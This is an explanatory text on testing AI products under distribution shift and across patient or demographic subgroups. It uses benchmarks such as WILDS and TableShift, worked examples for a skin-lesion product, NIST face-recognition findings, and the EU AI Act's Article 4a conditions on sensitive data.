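Camelyon17 contains about 450,000 small images cut from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model must decide whether the centre of each image contains tumour tissue. Developers train the model on images from three hospitals, tune it on images from a fourth, and test it on images from the fifth, which Koh and colleagues chose because its images looked most different. Half the images in each of the training, tuning and test sets show tumours, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

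Koh and colleagues trained the same network ten times with different random starting points. Average accuracy was 93.2% at the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. A provider that tested only at the fourth hospital and expected the same accuracy at the fifth would have overestimated it by 14.6 percentage points on average. Accuracy at the fifth also varied between the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points.

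**iWildCam** contains 203,029 photographs from 323 motion-triggered cameras. The model assigns each photograph to one of 182 classes, mostly animal species, with one class for empty pictures. It trains on photographs from 243 cameras and is tested on photographs from 48 others. The main score, macro F1, averages the F1 scores of all the classes, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Macro F1 fell from 47.0 on the training cameras to 31.0 on the new ones, while accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. Koh and colleagues suspect the model had linked particular species to particular locations.

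**FMoW** contains satellite images, which the model sorts into 62 types of building or land use. It trains on images from before 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 onwards. Both sets cover all five world regions, so the test includes new years but no new regions. Average accuracy fell from 59.7% to 53.0%. In Africa it fell from 69.1% to 32.3%, while in each of the other regions it fell by 3 to 11 points. Africa had been one of the two best regions on the older images, so breaking down those results by region would not have revealed the problem. Nor would the overall average for the newer images.

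| Data set | New in the test | Score | Training sources or years | New sources or years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| iWildCam | Cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| iWildCam | Cameras | Accuracy | 75.7% | 71.6% |
| FMoW | Years | Average accuracy | 59.7% | 53.0% |
| FMoW | Years | Accuracy in the worst region | 58.3% | 32.3% |

Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods designed to make models more robust to shifts, but none clearly beat ordinary training on these three data sets.

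The networks behind these scores were small by current standards. Those for iWildCam and FMoW were pretrained on ImageNet, and the one for Camelyon17 was not pretrained. The scores therefore don't indicate how a product built on a current pretrained model would perform. A high score from such a model would also be hard to interpret, because WILDS has been public for years and the model may have trained on it. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of an unseen test source doesn't address pretraining.

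### What to compare the result with

The usual way to measure a drop in performance is to test one model on unseen cases from its training sources and on cases from a new source. Koh and colleagues object that this mixes two effects. The model may do worse because it was not trained on the new source, but cases from that source may also be harder for any model. In some regions, for example, wheat grows so densely that individual heads are hard to detect, even for a model trained on data from those regions.

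WILDS separates the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the test cases by keeping the test cases the same and changing the training data. For Camelyon17, it moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. This puts the drop at about 12 points, compared with about 23 by the usual method. For the worst region in FMoW, a model trained partly on later images reached 48.6%, so the drop is 16 points instead of 26.

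Koh and colleagues think the 12-point figure for Camelyon17 is probably too low, because one slide adds little training data. The 23-point figure may be too high, because the images behind the 93.2% came from the same slides as the training images, and this kind of overlap inflates held-out results.

A clinic mainly needs to know how the software performs on its own patients and how that compares with the declared figure. Comparing the software with a version trained on some local data helps the provider choose a remedy. Suppose the software's sensitivity for melanoma is 95% at the original clinics and 88% in Poland. If a version trained with some Polish photographs reaches 94% on the same Polish test patients, the provider should collect more photographs there. If it reaches only 89%, more data of the same kind will probably not help. The Polish melanomas may be at an earlier stage, or the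 diagnoses less reliable, and the provider may have to declare a lower figure for Poland.

WILDS can't show how common large drops in performance are, because its data sets were selected for having them. It leaves out several realistic shifts in product and restaurant reviews because performance fell only modestly. WILDS also examines using records of police stops in New York to predict whether a suspect had a weapon. Performance differed greatly between racial groups and locations, but training specifically on the worst-served groups didn't reduce the differences, so the shift wasn't the cause. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that every product loses 20 points in a new place, or that a provider has made a mistake if it finds no drop.

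### Later years

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, built a similar collection for changes over time. Its five data sets contain school yearbook portraits, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and the titles of research papers. The researchers tested models in two ways:

- **With a fixed date.** The model trains on everything up to a date and is then tested on all later periods. The result is the average over those periods, together with the worst one.
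- **With a stream.** Developers train a model at each date and test it on the next few periods, as they would for a product they update often.

Both methods gave an average drop of 20%. Yao and colleagues selected data sets with substantial drops. They also wanted gradual changes, so the collection provides little evidence about sudden ones, such as a clinic replacing its cameras. Some of the gaps between training and test data are also much longer than a product would go without an update. For example, the yearbook model is trained on portraits from before 1970 and tested on portraits from the following decades.

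The lesion provider should choose the test that matches its release plans. If it intends to sell the same version for two years, it needs to know how the software performs on photographs taken two years after the training data. It can't wait two years for those photographs, but it can use the same procedure to train a copy on photographs taken up to 2024 and test the copy on photographs from 2026. The copy has to start from a base model whose training data ended by 2024, because a newer one might have been trained on the later photographs. The result shows how the copy handled the changes between 2024 and 2026, so it is only a guide to how quickly the current version's performance will decline.

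### Credit, benefits and other tables of records

Systems for credit, hiring and benefits usually work with tables of records. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) assembles 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks and compares 19 methods on them. The table shows the change in accuracy of a well-tuned standard model on six of the tasks.

| Prediction | What differs in the test | Change in accuracy |
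|---|---|---|
| Repayment of a home-equity loan | Outside estimate of the applicant's risk | −22.6 points |
| Public health insurance for people on low incomes | Disability status | −14.5 points |
| Readmission of diabetic patients to hospital | How the patient was admitted | −5.9 points |
| Receipt of food stamps | Region | −2.4 points |
| Unemployment | Level of education | −1.3 points |
| Income of at least $56,000 | Region | −1.3 points |

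Accuracy fell by less than three points in each of the three tasks that tested a move to another region of the United States. For some systems, a new type of applicant may therefore reduce accuracy more than a new place. But these data sets, too, are in the collection because accuracy changed.

Part of such a drop in accuracy can come from a change in how common the outcome is. Suppose a credit model correctly classifies 90% of people who repay and 50% of people who default. Its overall accuracy is 86% if 10% of borrowers default and 74% if 40% do, even though its accuracy for each group is unchanged. Gardner and colleagues found that held-out accuracy and the change in the frequency of outcomes together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on the shifted data. A credit provider should therefore report results for repayers and defaulters separately, as the lesion provider does for melanomas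 and benign lesions.

A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is harder to deal with. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues examined 86,000 model configurations on WhyShift, a collection of real shifts in five tabular data sets, and found that this was the most common kind of shift. Suppose two loan applicants have the same income, age and job, but one lives in a city with much higher rents and the form doesn't ask about rent. The same record carries a different risk of default in each city. Weighting the old cases to match the new city's incomes and ages won't correct this, because the old outcomes are wrong for the new city. The provider needs repayment records from the new city, which may take years to accumulate.

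None of the 15 tasks in TableShift is about hiring. A provider of software that ranks job applications would have to create its own test, for example by leaving whole employers or occupations out of the training data.

### Whether held-out accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

Shifted data are expensive, so providers would save a great deal if they could predict the shifted result from an ordinary held-out test. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that this often seems possible. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each on data like its training data and on shifted data. For many pairs of data sets, the results lay close to a line:

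Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = *a* + *b* · Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, which straightens the relation near 0% and 100%. The constants *a* and *b* are specific to each pair of data sets. The line explained 99.6% of the variation between models on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on FMoW. For example, if *a* = −0.4 and *b* = 0.9, a model with a held-out accuracy of 86% would score about 72% on the shifted data, and one with 90% would score about 77%.

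Camelyon17 was an exception. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new one. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the relation between the two accuracies. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the spread but didn't remove it.

Later work found cases where the relation reverses. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment on handwritten digits in which colour was more closely tied to the label in training than in the test. Models with higher held-out accuracy did better on the shifted data when few training labels were wrong, but worse when many were. Wrong labels also reversed the relation on a version of the satellite images, but not when training stopped before the models had fitted all the labels. Medical diagnoses contain errors too, so the reversal could also occur in models trained on them.

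Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, dispute what the line means. A model that relies on a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass around them, should do badly when cows stand on sand. They argue that the line appears on many popular benchmarks because the shifted data don't include changes that make the shortcuts harmful. If they are right, a model can do well on such a benchmark and still fail when a shortcut stops working.

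Pooling different kinds of shifted cases can also hide failures, as Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) demonstrate in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They used an algorithm to search widely used benchmarks for groups of similar cases on which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse. They report that some of these groups contained more than half of the shifted test set. A good average therefore can't rule out such groups, but the study doesn't show that a provider would meet them often, because the algorithm was searching for them.

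A hypothetical comparison of two lesion models shows how this happens. Suppose a fifth of the photographs from new clinics contain ink marks, but the marks no longer indicate melanoma.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 86% | 90% |
| New clinics, photographs without ink | 80% | 88% |
| New clinics, photographs with ink | 75% | 60% |
| New clinics, all photographs | 79% | 82% |

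Model B is better on the held-out data and on the new clinics as a whole, but much worse on photographs with ink.

If the linear relationship that Miller and colleagues found between held-out and shifted accuracy holds in a product's field, a provider has good reason to choose the candidate with the highest held-out accuracy. The provider still needs a shifted test, because the relationship can predict a level of accuracy only after somebody has tested many models on the shifted data. A provider that has such data can test its own product on them.

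If Salaudeen's two papers are right, a shifted test is necessary, but the average score on it isn't enough. An assessor should also ask for results by site and device, and for a test in which any known shortcut leads to the wrong answer. For the lesion software, this could be a set of benign lesions with ink marks and melanomas without them. Assuming that the average isn't enough is safer for a conformity assessment, because an assessor can't tell in advance whether a product will behave like the satellite models or the tissue models.

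### Leaving out whole clinics

A provider with data from several sites can run a shifted test of its own by treating each site in turn as new:

1. Choose what to leave out. It should be something that customers will often have and the training data won't, such as a new clinic, a new phone model or a later year.
2. Put all the data from one clinic aside before any preparation, including the choice of features and settings.
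3. Train a model on the other clinics, using the same procedure as for the product.
4. Test it once on the clinic left out, then repeat the process for every other clinic.
5. Report each result separately as well as the average.

To test on a different period, the provider should always hold out the latest data, so that the model isn't trained on data from after the test period. To test on different devices, it helps if each clinic uses more than one type of phone. When every clinic has its own type, nobody can tell whether a drop in performance comes from the phone or the patients.

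Suppose the lesion provider has 5,000 photographs from five clinics, with 100 melanomas from each clinic, and leaves out one clinic at a time.

| Clinic left out | Melanomas detected out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A | 94 |
| B | 93 |
| C | 95 |
| D | 92 |
| E | 78 |

The average sensitivity is 90.4%. If the provider treated the 500 melanomas as independent cases, the 95% interval would run from about 87.5% to 92.8%. But the claim is about clinics that the software has never seen, and the provider has tried only five of them. The interval should therefore come from the differences between clinics:

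mean ± *t* · *s* / √*n* = 90.4 ± 2.78 × 7.02 / √5 = 90.4 ± 8.7

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the five results, *n* is the number of clinics, and *t* is the multiplier for a 95% interval with five values. The interval runs from about 82% to 99%. The 500 melanomas give about as much information on the average clinic as 88 independent melanomas would, and thousands more photographs from the same five clinics would hardly narrow the interval. If new clinics vary as much as these, the provider would need about 24 clinics to reduce the margin of error to three percentage points.

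A customer wants to know about its own clinic, which may be far from the average. The interval for one further clinic is wider:

90.4 ± 2.78 × 7.02 × √(1 + 1/5) = 90.4 ± 21.4

The interval runs from about 69% to above 100%, which is impossible. Both calculations assume that results vary between clinics in a roughly normal distribution, which clinic E makes doubtful. The five models also share most of their training data, so their results aren't fully independent. The intervals are therefore approximate, but they are much closer to the truth than one calculated without accounting for differences between clinics.

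Clinic E's result matters more than the average. Its sensitivity is probably between 69% and 86%, below the 90% the provider needs. Without clinic E, the average would be 93.5%, with an interval from about 91% to 96%, and the software would seem to pass. The provider may leave clinic E out only for a reason that also applies to customers. If clinic E used a lens that the instructions forbid, and the software rejects photographs taken with that lens, its result falls outside the conditions of use. If clinic E differs only in having more patients with dark skin, its result has to count.

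If the provider corrects the cause, for example by adding photographs from similar clinics, it needs data from another clinic of the same kind to check the correction.

Leaving out each clinic in turn also tests five different models, none of which is the one on sale. The final model is normally trained on all five clinics and may do slightly better at new ones, or its results may differ by chance, as with Camelyon17. The provider should therefore keep some clinics out of development altogether and test the final model on them. The earlier tests show how much results vary, which helps the provider decide how many clinics the final test needs.

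### A study across devices, people and 34 months

Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) report a test of this kind in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*. Their system locates a person in a mine using a smartphone's magnetic sensor. This works because ore and rock distort the Earth's magnetic field differently in each place. They collected data in a historic silver mine and a former uranium mine in Germany, and trained 7,003 models.

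They tested the models in four stages, each introducing more that was new. The score is macro precision, which is the share of the model's reports of a location that are correct, averaged over all locations. In the silver mine, they trained the same 112 configurations for each of the first three stages.

| Stage | New in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Nothing | 0.992 |
| Other device | Phone | 0.797 |
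| Other person | Phone and person | 0.532 |

Results on the random split looked almost perfect partly because of leakage. Each case was a window of up to 700 consecutive sensor readings, and the next window could start one reading later, so two neighbouring windows could share 99.86% of their readings. The random split put many of these near-copies in both the training and test sets. It was also a poor guide for choosing a configuration. After the researchers excluded a type of input that failed everywhere, a configuration's rank on the random split had almost no relation to its rank on a new phone or with a new person.

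For the fourth stage, they returned to the silver mine after 34 months and tested the unchanged models with a phone that hadn't existed during training. Only 42 of the 95 original locations were still accessible. For the type of input that did best, the median score on a new person fell from 0.66 in the original campaign to 0.42 on the 42 locations. Guessing among them would give 0.02.

Platte and colleagues did not attribute the whole change to time. Scoring all 95 locations would have given 0.19, a drop of 47 points, but about half of that drop arises only because the score counts the 53 inaccessible locations as failures. The other 23 points are an upper limit on how much the magnetic patterns had changed, because someone had removed the original markers and the researchers had to reconstruct their positions. A provider that finds a large drop in a later test should first check in the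 same way whether the categories or the labelling have changed.

They also trained some configurations many times to see how much luck was involved. One of them failed in 34 of 77 trainings, each time naming a single location for every case, while the other 43 scored between 0.07 and 0.75. The average of 0.33 was far above the score from guessing, so a test based on the average would have accepted the configuration. They therefore require the fifth percentile, the score that 95% of trainings exceed, to be at least a set multiple of the score from guessing, and they try multiples of five and ten. In the later test, the system must also avoid naming inaccessible locations too often.

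The minimal version of their protocol has two parts:

- Train one chosen configuration 59 times, leaving out a device, and take the worst result. The chance that all 59 trainings score above the true fifth percentile is 0.95^59, or about 5%, so the worst result is a 95% lower limit for it.
- Test the stored models again on later recordings, with no new training.

This took 22 hours on a graphics processor, under 1% of the computing time for the whole study.

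The protocol requires few resources, but the 59 trainings measure only the random variation between trainings. The study had two people in each mine, and the later test consisted of two walks. More trainings don't make up for this, just as more photographs don't make up for having only five clinics. The researchers estimate that the choice of locations adds an uncertainty of about 0.08 to the later score, several times the variation between trainings. A provider that sells one fixed version can test that version directly and should spend its money on more people and devices. Repeated training is more useful for a product that the provider retrains every few months, because each release may perform differently by chance.

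Platte and colleagues' pass mark is also too weak for most high-risk uses. One configuration with a fifth percentile of 0.39 passed the later test at ten times the score from guessing, so well over half of its location reports could be wrong. A provider that adopts the protocol should base the threshold on its own risk analysis. Platte and colleagues relate the protocol to the AI Act's rules on testing, declared accuracy and monitoring after sale, but leave the legal assessment to others.

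### What public collections can contribute

Like the HAM10000 skin images, these collections seldom match a product's conditions of use, so they can't support the accuracy its provider declares. Camelyon17's slides come from only five Dutch hospitals and are cut into small images, half of which show tumours. A product would examine whole slides, where tumours may be rare or absent. TableShift's data on loans and benefits are American, and a European lender works with different records and laws.

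Public datasets can still help before the provider has much data of its own. The tissue slides, for example, differ between hospitals mainly because laboratories stain them differently. A provider of pathology software can therefore record the staining method at every site and make sure its test includes several methods. Public data from many sites also give a first estimate of how much results vary between sites, which helps the provider decide how many sites to recruit.

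Developers can also use the collections to compare training methods, with some caution. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that methods that did best on one benchmark for misleading shortcuts did poorly on another, and recommends choosing a method on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand. For the lesion provider, that would be a collection of skin photographs from many clinics, with each photograph's clinic recorded. If the provider finds such a collection from a country it plans to enter, and has checked that none of the photographs are in its training data, a poor result on it is a good reason to recruit test clinics in that country first.

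## Measuring performance for subgroups

Testing clinic by clinic shows where the software does badly, but not which patients it does badly for. The software may do well overall at a clinic and still often miss melanomas in a small group of patients there.

### How an average hides a failing group

When the lesion provider sorts its 200 test melanomas by skin tone, it finds that only 15 were on darker skin.

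| Test melanomas | Number | Detected | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 190 | 95.0% | 91.0% to 97.6% |
| Lighter skin | 185 | 178 | 96.2% | 92.4% to 98.5% |
| Darker skin | 15 | 12 | 80.0% | 51.9% to 95.7% |

The overall sensitivity is an average of the two groups, weighted by size:

overall sensitivity = 0.925 × 96.2% + 0.075 × 80.0% = 95.0%

Darker skin has so little weight in overall sensitivity that the overall figure would still be 92.7% if sensitivity on darker skin were 50%. The rule of at most 11 misses in 200 also gives little protection. If the software missed seven melanomas on lighter skin, it could miss four of the 15 on darker skin and still pass.

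The provider needs a sensitivity of at least 90%. The interval for darker skin extends well above and below 90%, so the test doesn't show whether the software meets that requirement for these patients. There is some evidence that sensitivity differs between the groups. If the ten misses had fallen at random among the 200 melanomas, three or more would have been on darker skin only 3% of the time. But a provider that compares many groups is likely to find a gap like this by chance.

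### How many more cases the provider needs

To claim 90% sensitivity for darker skin, the provider has to apply its pass rule to that group alone. The smallest test that could support the claim has no misses:

0.9^*n* ≤ 0.025, so *n* ≥ ln 0.025 / ln 0.9 = 35.01

That requires detecting all of 36 melanomas, which software with a true detection rate of 95% would do only 16% of the time. For a 70% chance of passing, the provider needs 200 melanomas on darker skin, as many as in the whole original test. It has 15, so it needs 185 more, or 285 more for an 88% chance.

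Showing that the software fails takes less data. If the measured sensitivity stayed at 80%, 55 melanomas would be enough, because the interval for 44 out of 55 ends just below 90%. The provider could therefore check the results after 40 more cases and stop if the software was clearly failing. This early check doesn't raise the chance of a false pass, as long as the provider never stops early to declare success.

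The provider has to look specifically for patients with melanoma on darker skin, because sampling melanomas at random would be very slow. If 7.5% of melanomas are on darker skin, it would have to collect about 2,470 more at random to get the 185 missing cases.

### Groups named in advance

Annex IV of the AI Act, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires the provider to state the system's overall expected accuracy and its accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom it is intended to be used. The Act doesn't list these groups. The lesion provider can start with the attributes in its conditions of use, such as skin tone and camera, and add age, sex and anything in the risk file that could make a melanoma harder to recognise.

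A provider has to choose the subgroups before collecting the data, because it can't sort cases by something nobody recorded. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises marking the relevant subsets of the test set and keeping the information that identifies them. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends that developers routinely report sensitivity and specificity for each subgroup, with confidence intervals. It suggests grouping cases by factors such as cancer stage, earlier treatment and the scanner used.

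A performance gap between groups can be hard to explain because groups overlap. Suppose the lesion software detects 96% of melanomas photographed with a new phone and 76% of those photographed with an old one, regardless of skin tone. If clinics used the old phone for 150 of 200 melanomas on darker skin but only 20 of 200 on lighter skin, sensitivity would be 81% for darker skin and 94% for lighter skin, a gap due entirely to the phones.

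*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* tests models that classify small regions of a mammogram as normal or abnormal, and accounts for how race, age, breast density and image features are related. Architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, still raised the risk of a missed abnormality. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with misses, though density did affect false alarms. A provider that had compared only racial groups might have collected more images from one group when it needed more images of distorted tissue.

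Adjusting for such overlaps helps a provider choose the remedy. The pass rule should still use the unadjusted result, because a patient with darker skin whose clinic has the old phone faces the higher risk of a missed melanoma whatever the cause.

### Intersections of groups

A system can perform tolerably well for women overall and for people with darker skin overall, yet badly for women with darker skin. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known demonstration of this, tested commercial software that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. Existing collections of faces had too few women with darker skin to measure the problem; one of them, Adience, was 86% lighter-skinned. The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, chosen partly because many of their legislators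 were women. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers merged into lighter and darker groups.

| Share of faces misclassified, 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Women with darker skin | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Men with lighter skin | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

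Women with darker skin made up 21% of the portraits but more than 60% of each product's errors. For Face++, men with darker skin had one of the lowest error rates, 0.7%, so anyone comparing error rates by skin tone alone would have misidentified the source of the errors.

The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and the legislators' skin tones varied. All of Microsoft's errors there were on women with darker skin. They cautioned that the cause might not be skin tone itself, which may go together with facial features or styles of dress that were rare in the training data.

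The method is still current, although these products are long out of date. Its main limit is the number of cases. If the lesion provider splits its 15 melanomas on darker skin by sex, it has seven or eight in each group, and adding three age bands leaves two or three in each. The provider should name the few intersections where it has a specific reason to expect poor performance, and collect enough cases for those.

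### Groups that nobody labelled

Some groups on which a model performs poorly aren't identified in any record. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) showed that a single diagnosis can cover several visually different conditions, and that a model can perform much worse on some of them than on others. The researchers called this hidden stratification and tried three ways of finding it.

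In one method, a specialist divides the diagnosis into subtypes and labels the test cases accordingly. A radiologist did this for a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall, and found that it detected 91.1% of fractures of one uncommon type and 90.0% of subtle fractures. Labelling takes a lot of time and covers only the subtypes the specialist thinks of.

Another way to find subgroups on which a model performs poorly is to look for a pattern in its errors. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a model that detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether it had a drain. The area under the curve was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. About 80% of the cases had a drain, so the overall score mostly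 reflected patients whom doctors had already treated and who were in less danger than those without a drain.

Labelling the correctly classified cases was essential, because errors alone don't give a rate. If four of the lesion software's ten misses were pink melanomas, its detection rate for pink melanomas would be 95% if the test set contained 80 of them, but 60% if it contained ten.

The third way is to group cases automatically. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a standard algorithm to group X-rays with similar internal representations in the model. Among cases of collapsed lung, drains appeared in 17% of the cluster with many errors and 84% of the cluster with few, a difference that a person comparing the clusters would probably have noticed. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method didn't separate the subtypes the radiologist had identified.

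*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) offers a reason for such failures. Developers train a network to ignore variations that don't matter for the diagnosis, such as differences in how a machine took the image. If the training works, those variations leave little trace in the network's internal numbers, so clustering those numbers may miss a group defined by such a variation. The paper searches the images' frequency patterns instead. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes another way to find groups in medical images that lack group labels, and points out that the groups on which systems fail often don't match the information developers have.

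### Results for the worst group

Once a provider has results by group, it can report worst-group performance. WILDS uses this score for CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or non-toxic. Koh and colleagues split the comments mentioning each of eight identities, such as Christian, Black or female, into toxic and non-toxic, which gave 16 overlapping groups. A standard model classified 92.2% of all comments correctly, but only 56.0% of those in its worst group.

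When toxic and harmless comments are in separate groups, each group's score reflects only one kind of error. If a group mixed the two, a model could remove many harmless comments that mention Black people and still score well on that group.

Koh and colleagues also tried a training method that gives more weight to groups with high error. It raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points to 70.0%, which is still poor, and lowered average accuracy by about two points to 89.9%.

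Much larger differences appear in face recognition. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, which the US standards institute NIST last updated in December 2025, describes tests in which software searches a database for the person in a photograph. The database held border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 people, and the searches used photographs of about 654,000 people. NIST compared eight groups, made up of men and women born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia.

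In one result NIST highlights, the software wrongly matched East Asian women who weren't in the database about 200 times as often as Eastern European women. Part of this difference arose because the database contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women for the software to confuse them with. To estimate the error per comparison, NIST divides each group's rate by the number of people in that group, which reduces the ratio to about 60. In another result, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Large gaps are therefore not inevitable, and a provider can choose an algorithm partly by how small its gaps are.

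Miss rates varied much less between groups than false match rates did. NIST attributes many misses to poor photography, such as underexposure of dark skin, but false match rates differ between groups even with excellent pictures. Testing only on better photographs would therefore not remove the differences in false matches.

NIST also examined software that compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. One algorithm's threshold was meant to give about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. The rate was one in 16,000 for pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, and one in 72 for pairs of Nigerian women over 65. NIST advises setting the threshold so that the group with the highest false match rate stays within the limit. Other groups then get fewer false matches than the limit allows, but the software more often fails to match two photographs of the same person. A system usually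 can't apply a different threshold to each group, because it has no information about which group the person in the photograph belongs to.

The lesion provider faces the same choice. It could lower the risk score that triggers a referral until sensitivity on darker skin reached 90%, but this would lead to more unnecessary referrals among all patients.

### Methods for small groups

**Oversampling** is the most direct remedy because it adds the missing evidence, but the extra cases may differ from those the software will be used on. Melanomas on dark skin occur relatively often on the soles, palms or under the nails. If the lesion provider recruited its 185 extra patients from a specialist hospital, it might get many tumours of this kind, at a later stage than those in family practices. The measured performance could then reflect the type of tumour more than skin tone.

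**Pooling** borrows information from other groups. It treats the small group as if it came with some extra cases that have the overall result:

pooled estimate = (cases detected + *m* × overall sensitivity) / (cases in the group + *m*)

A larger *m* means the provider expects the groups to be more alike. With *m* = 10, the estimate for darker skin is (12 + 9.5) / 25 = 86%. With *m* = 30, it is 90%. When there are dozens of groups, the provider can estimate *m* from how much their results vary, and pooling then keeps small groups from looking very good or very bad by chance. With two groups, *m* is little more than an assumption, and a provider can lift a failing group over the threshold by choosing a large enough value. Pooled estimates are useful for deciding where to collect more data, but a provider shouldn't use them to claim that a small group passes.

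**Correcting for many comparisons** reduces false alarms but also makes real failures harder to find. Suppose the provider examines 20 groups with 15 melanomas each and investigates every group with too many misses.

| Misses that trigger an investigation | Chance of at least one false alarm if all 20 groups have 95% sensitivity | Chance of noticing a group with 80% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 52% | 60% |
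| 4 or more | 10% | 35% |
| 5 or more | 1% | 16% |

A Bonferroni correction that limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% would require five misses. The provider would then overlook a group with 80% sensitivity five times out of six. Because overlooking a group leaves patients undiagnosed, while a false alarm only leads to some extra testing, the provider should investigate at three misses and use new cases to find out which alarms were real.

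Automatic searches make this problem more serious, because an algorithm can examine thousands of groups and will always find one on which the model performs badly. The provider should run the search on validation data, have a dermatologist describe what the cases in a suspicious cluster share, and measure performance on test cases that fit the description. If nobody can describe the group, the provider can't recruit more of its members or warn users about it.

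### Sensitive data and Article 4a

All these methods except automatic searches require data on who belongs to which group. European data protection law restricts the use of special categories of personal data, which include data on health and racial or ethnic origin but not age or sex. Skin tone isn't listed either, but it can reveal ethnic origin, and the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the categories to include data that reveal such facts indirectly. The lesion provider should therefore assume that the restrictions apply to skin tone data.

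Article 4a, which the European Union's 2026 amendment put in place of Article 10(5), lets providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. It keeps the old conditions but is already in force, so that providers can start before the high-risk requirements apply. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the provider must meet six conditions:

- **(a)** Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
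- **(b)** Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- **(c)** Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the provider documents that access.
- **(d)** No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- **(e)** The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
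- **(f)** Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

The lesion provider can probably meet condition (a), because digitally darkening photographs of light skin wouldn't show how melanomas look on dark skin. Other providers may have to consider a substitute. NIST has no data on ethnicity, so it uses country of birth and chooses countries with little recent migration from other continents. Country of birth wouldn't work well as a substitute for applicants in Paris or Amsterdam.

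Conditions (d) and (e) conflict with good testing practice. An assessor checking the result for darker skin needs to know which 15 patients it covers, but a notified body is arguably another party under condition (d). The same condition could stop a provider from giving labelled test cases to an outside custodian. Once the provider has deleted the labels under condition (e), it can't measure the next version on the same groups or correct a mistake in the first analysis. It is also unclear when a bias counts as "corrected", since confirming a correction requires the labels.

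Some of these problems have practical solutions. The provider can keep totals such as "12 of 15" after it deletes the individual labels, as long as the totals don't identify anyone. It can set a retention period that lasts until the conformity assessment ends, and treat the bias as uncorrected until a new test confirms the fix. An assessor could watch the provider run the analysis and see only the totals. The provider would have to label new patients for each new release, but it should be recruiting them anyway if it doesn't reuse its test set.

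Patients' explicit consent is another possible legal basis for keeping the labels. But the amended Article 10(1) lists Article 4a(1) among the quality criteria for data sets, and the amendment leaves unclear whether this makes the six conditions apply even with consent.

Article 4a also lets deployers (the organisations that use a system) process sensitive data for the same purpose and under the same conditions. A chain of clinics could therefore check the lesion software's results by skin tone on its own patients, though the Article doesn't require it to.

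### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Results for subgroups can change between testing and real use even when a developer has worked hard on them. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to flag welfare applications that should be checked more closely for errors or fraud. MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project in 2025 with the city's cooperation.

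The city didn't give the model applicants' nationality or sex. In tests, the first version still wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, presumably because other inputs were related to migration background. The developers reweighted the training cases to even out the results, and the differences in testing shrank. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city ended the project.

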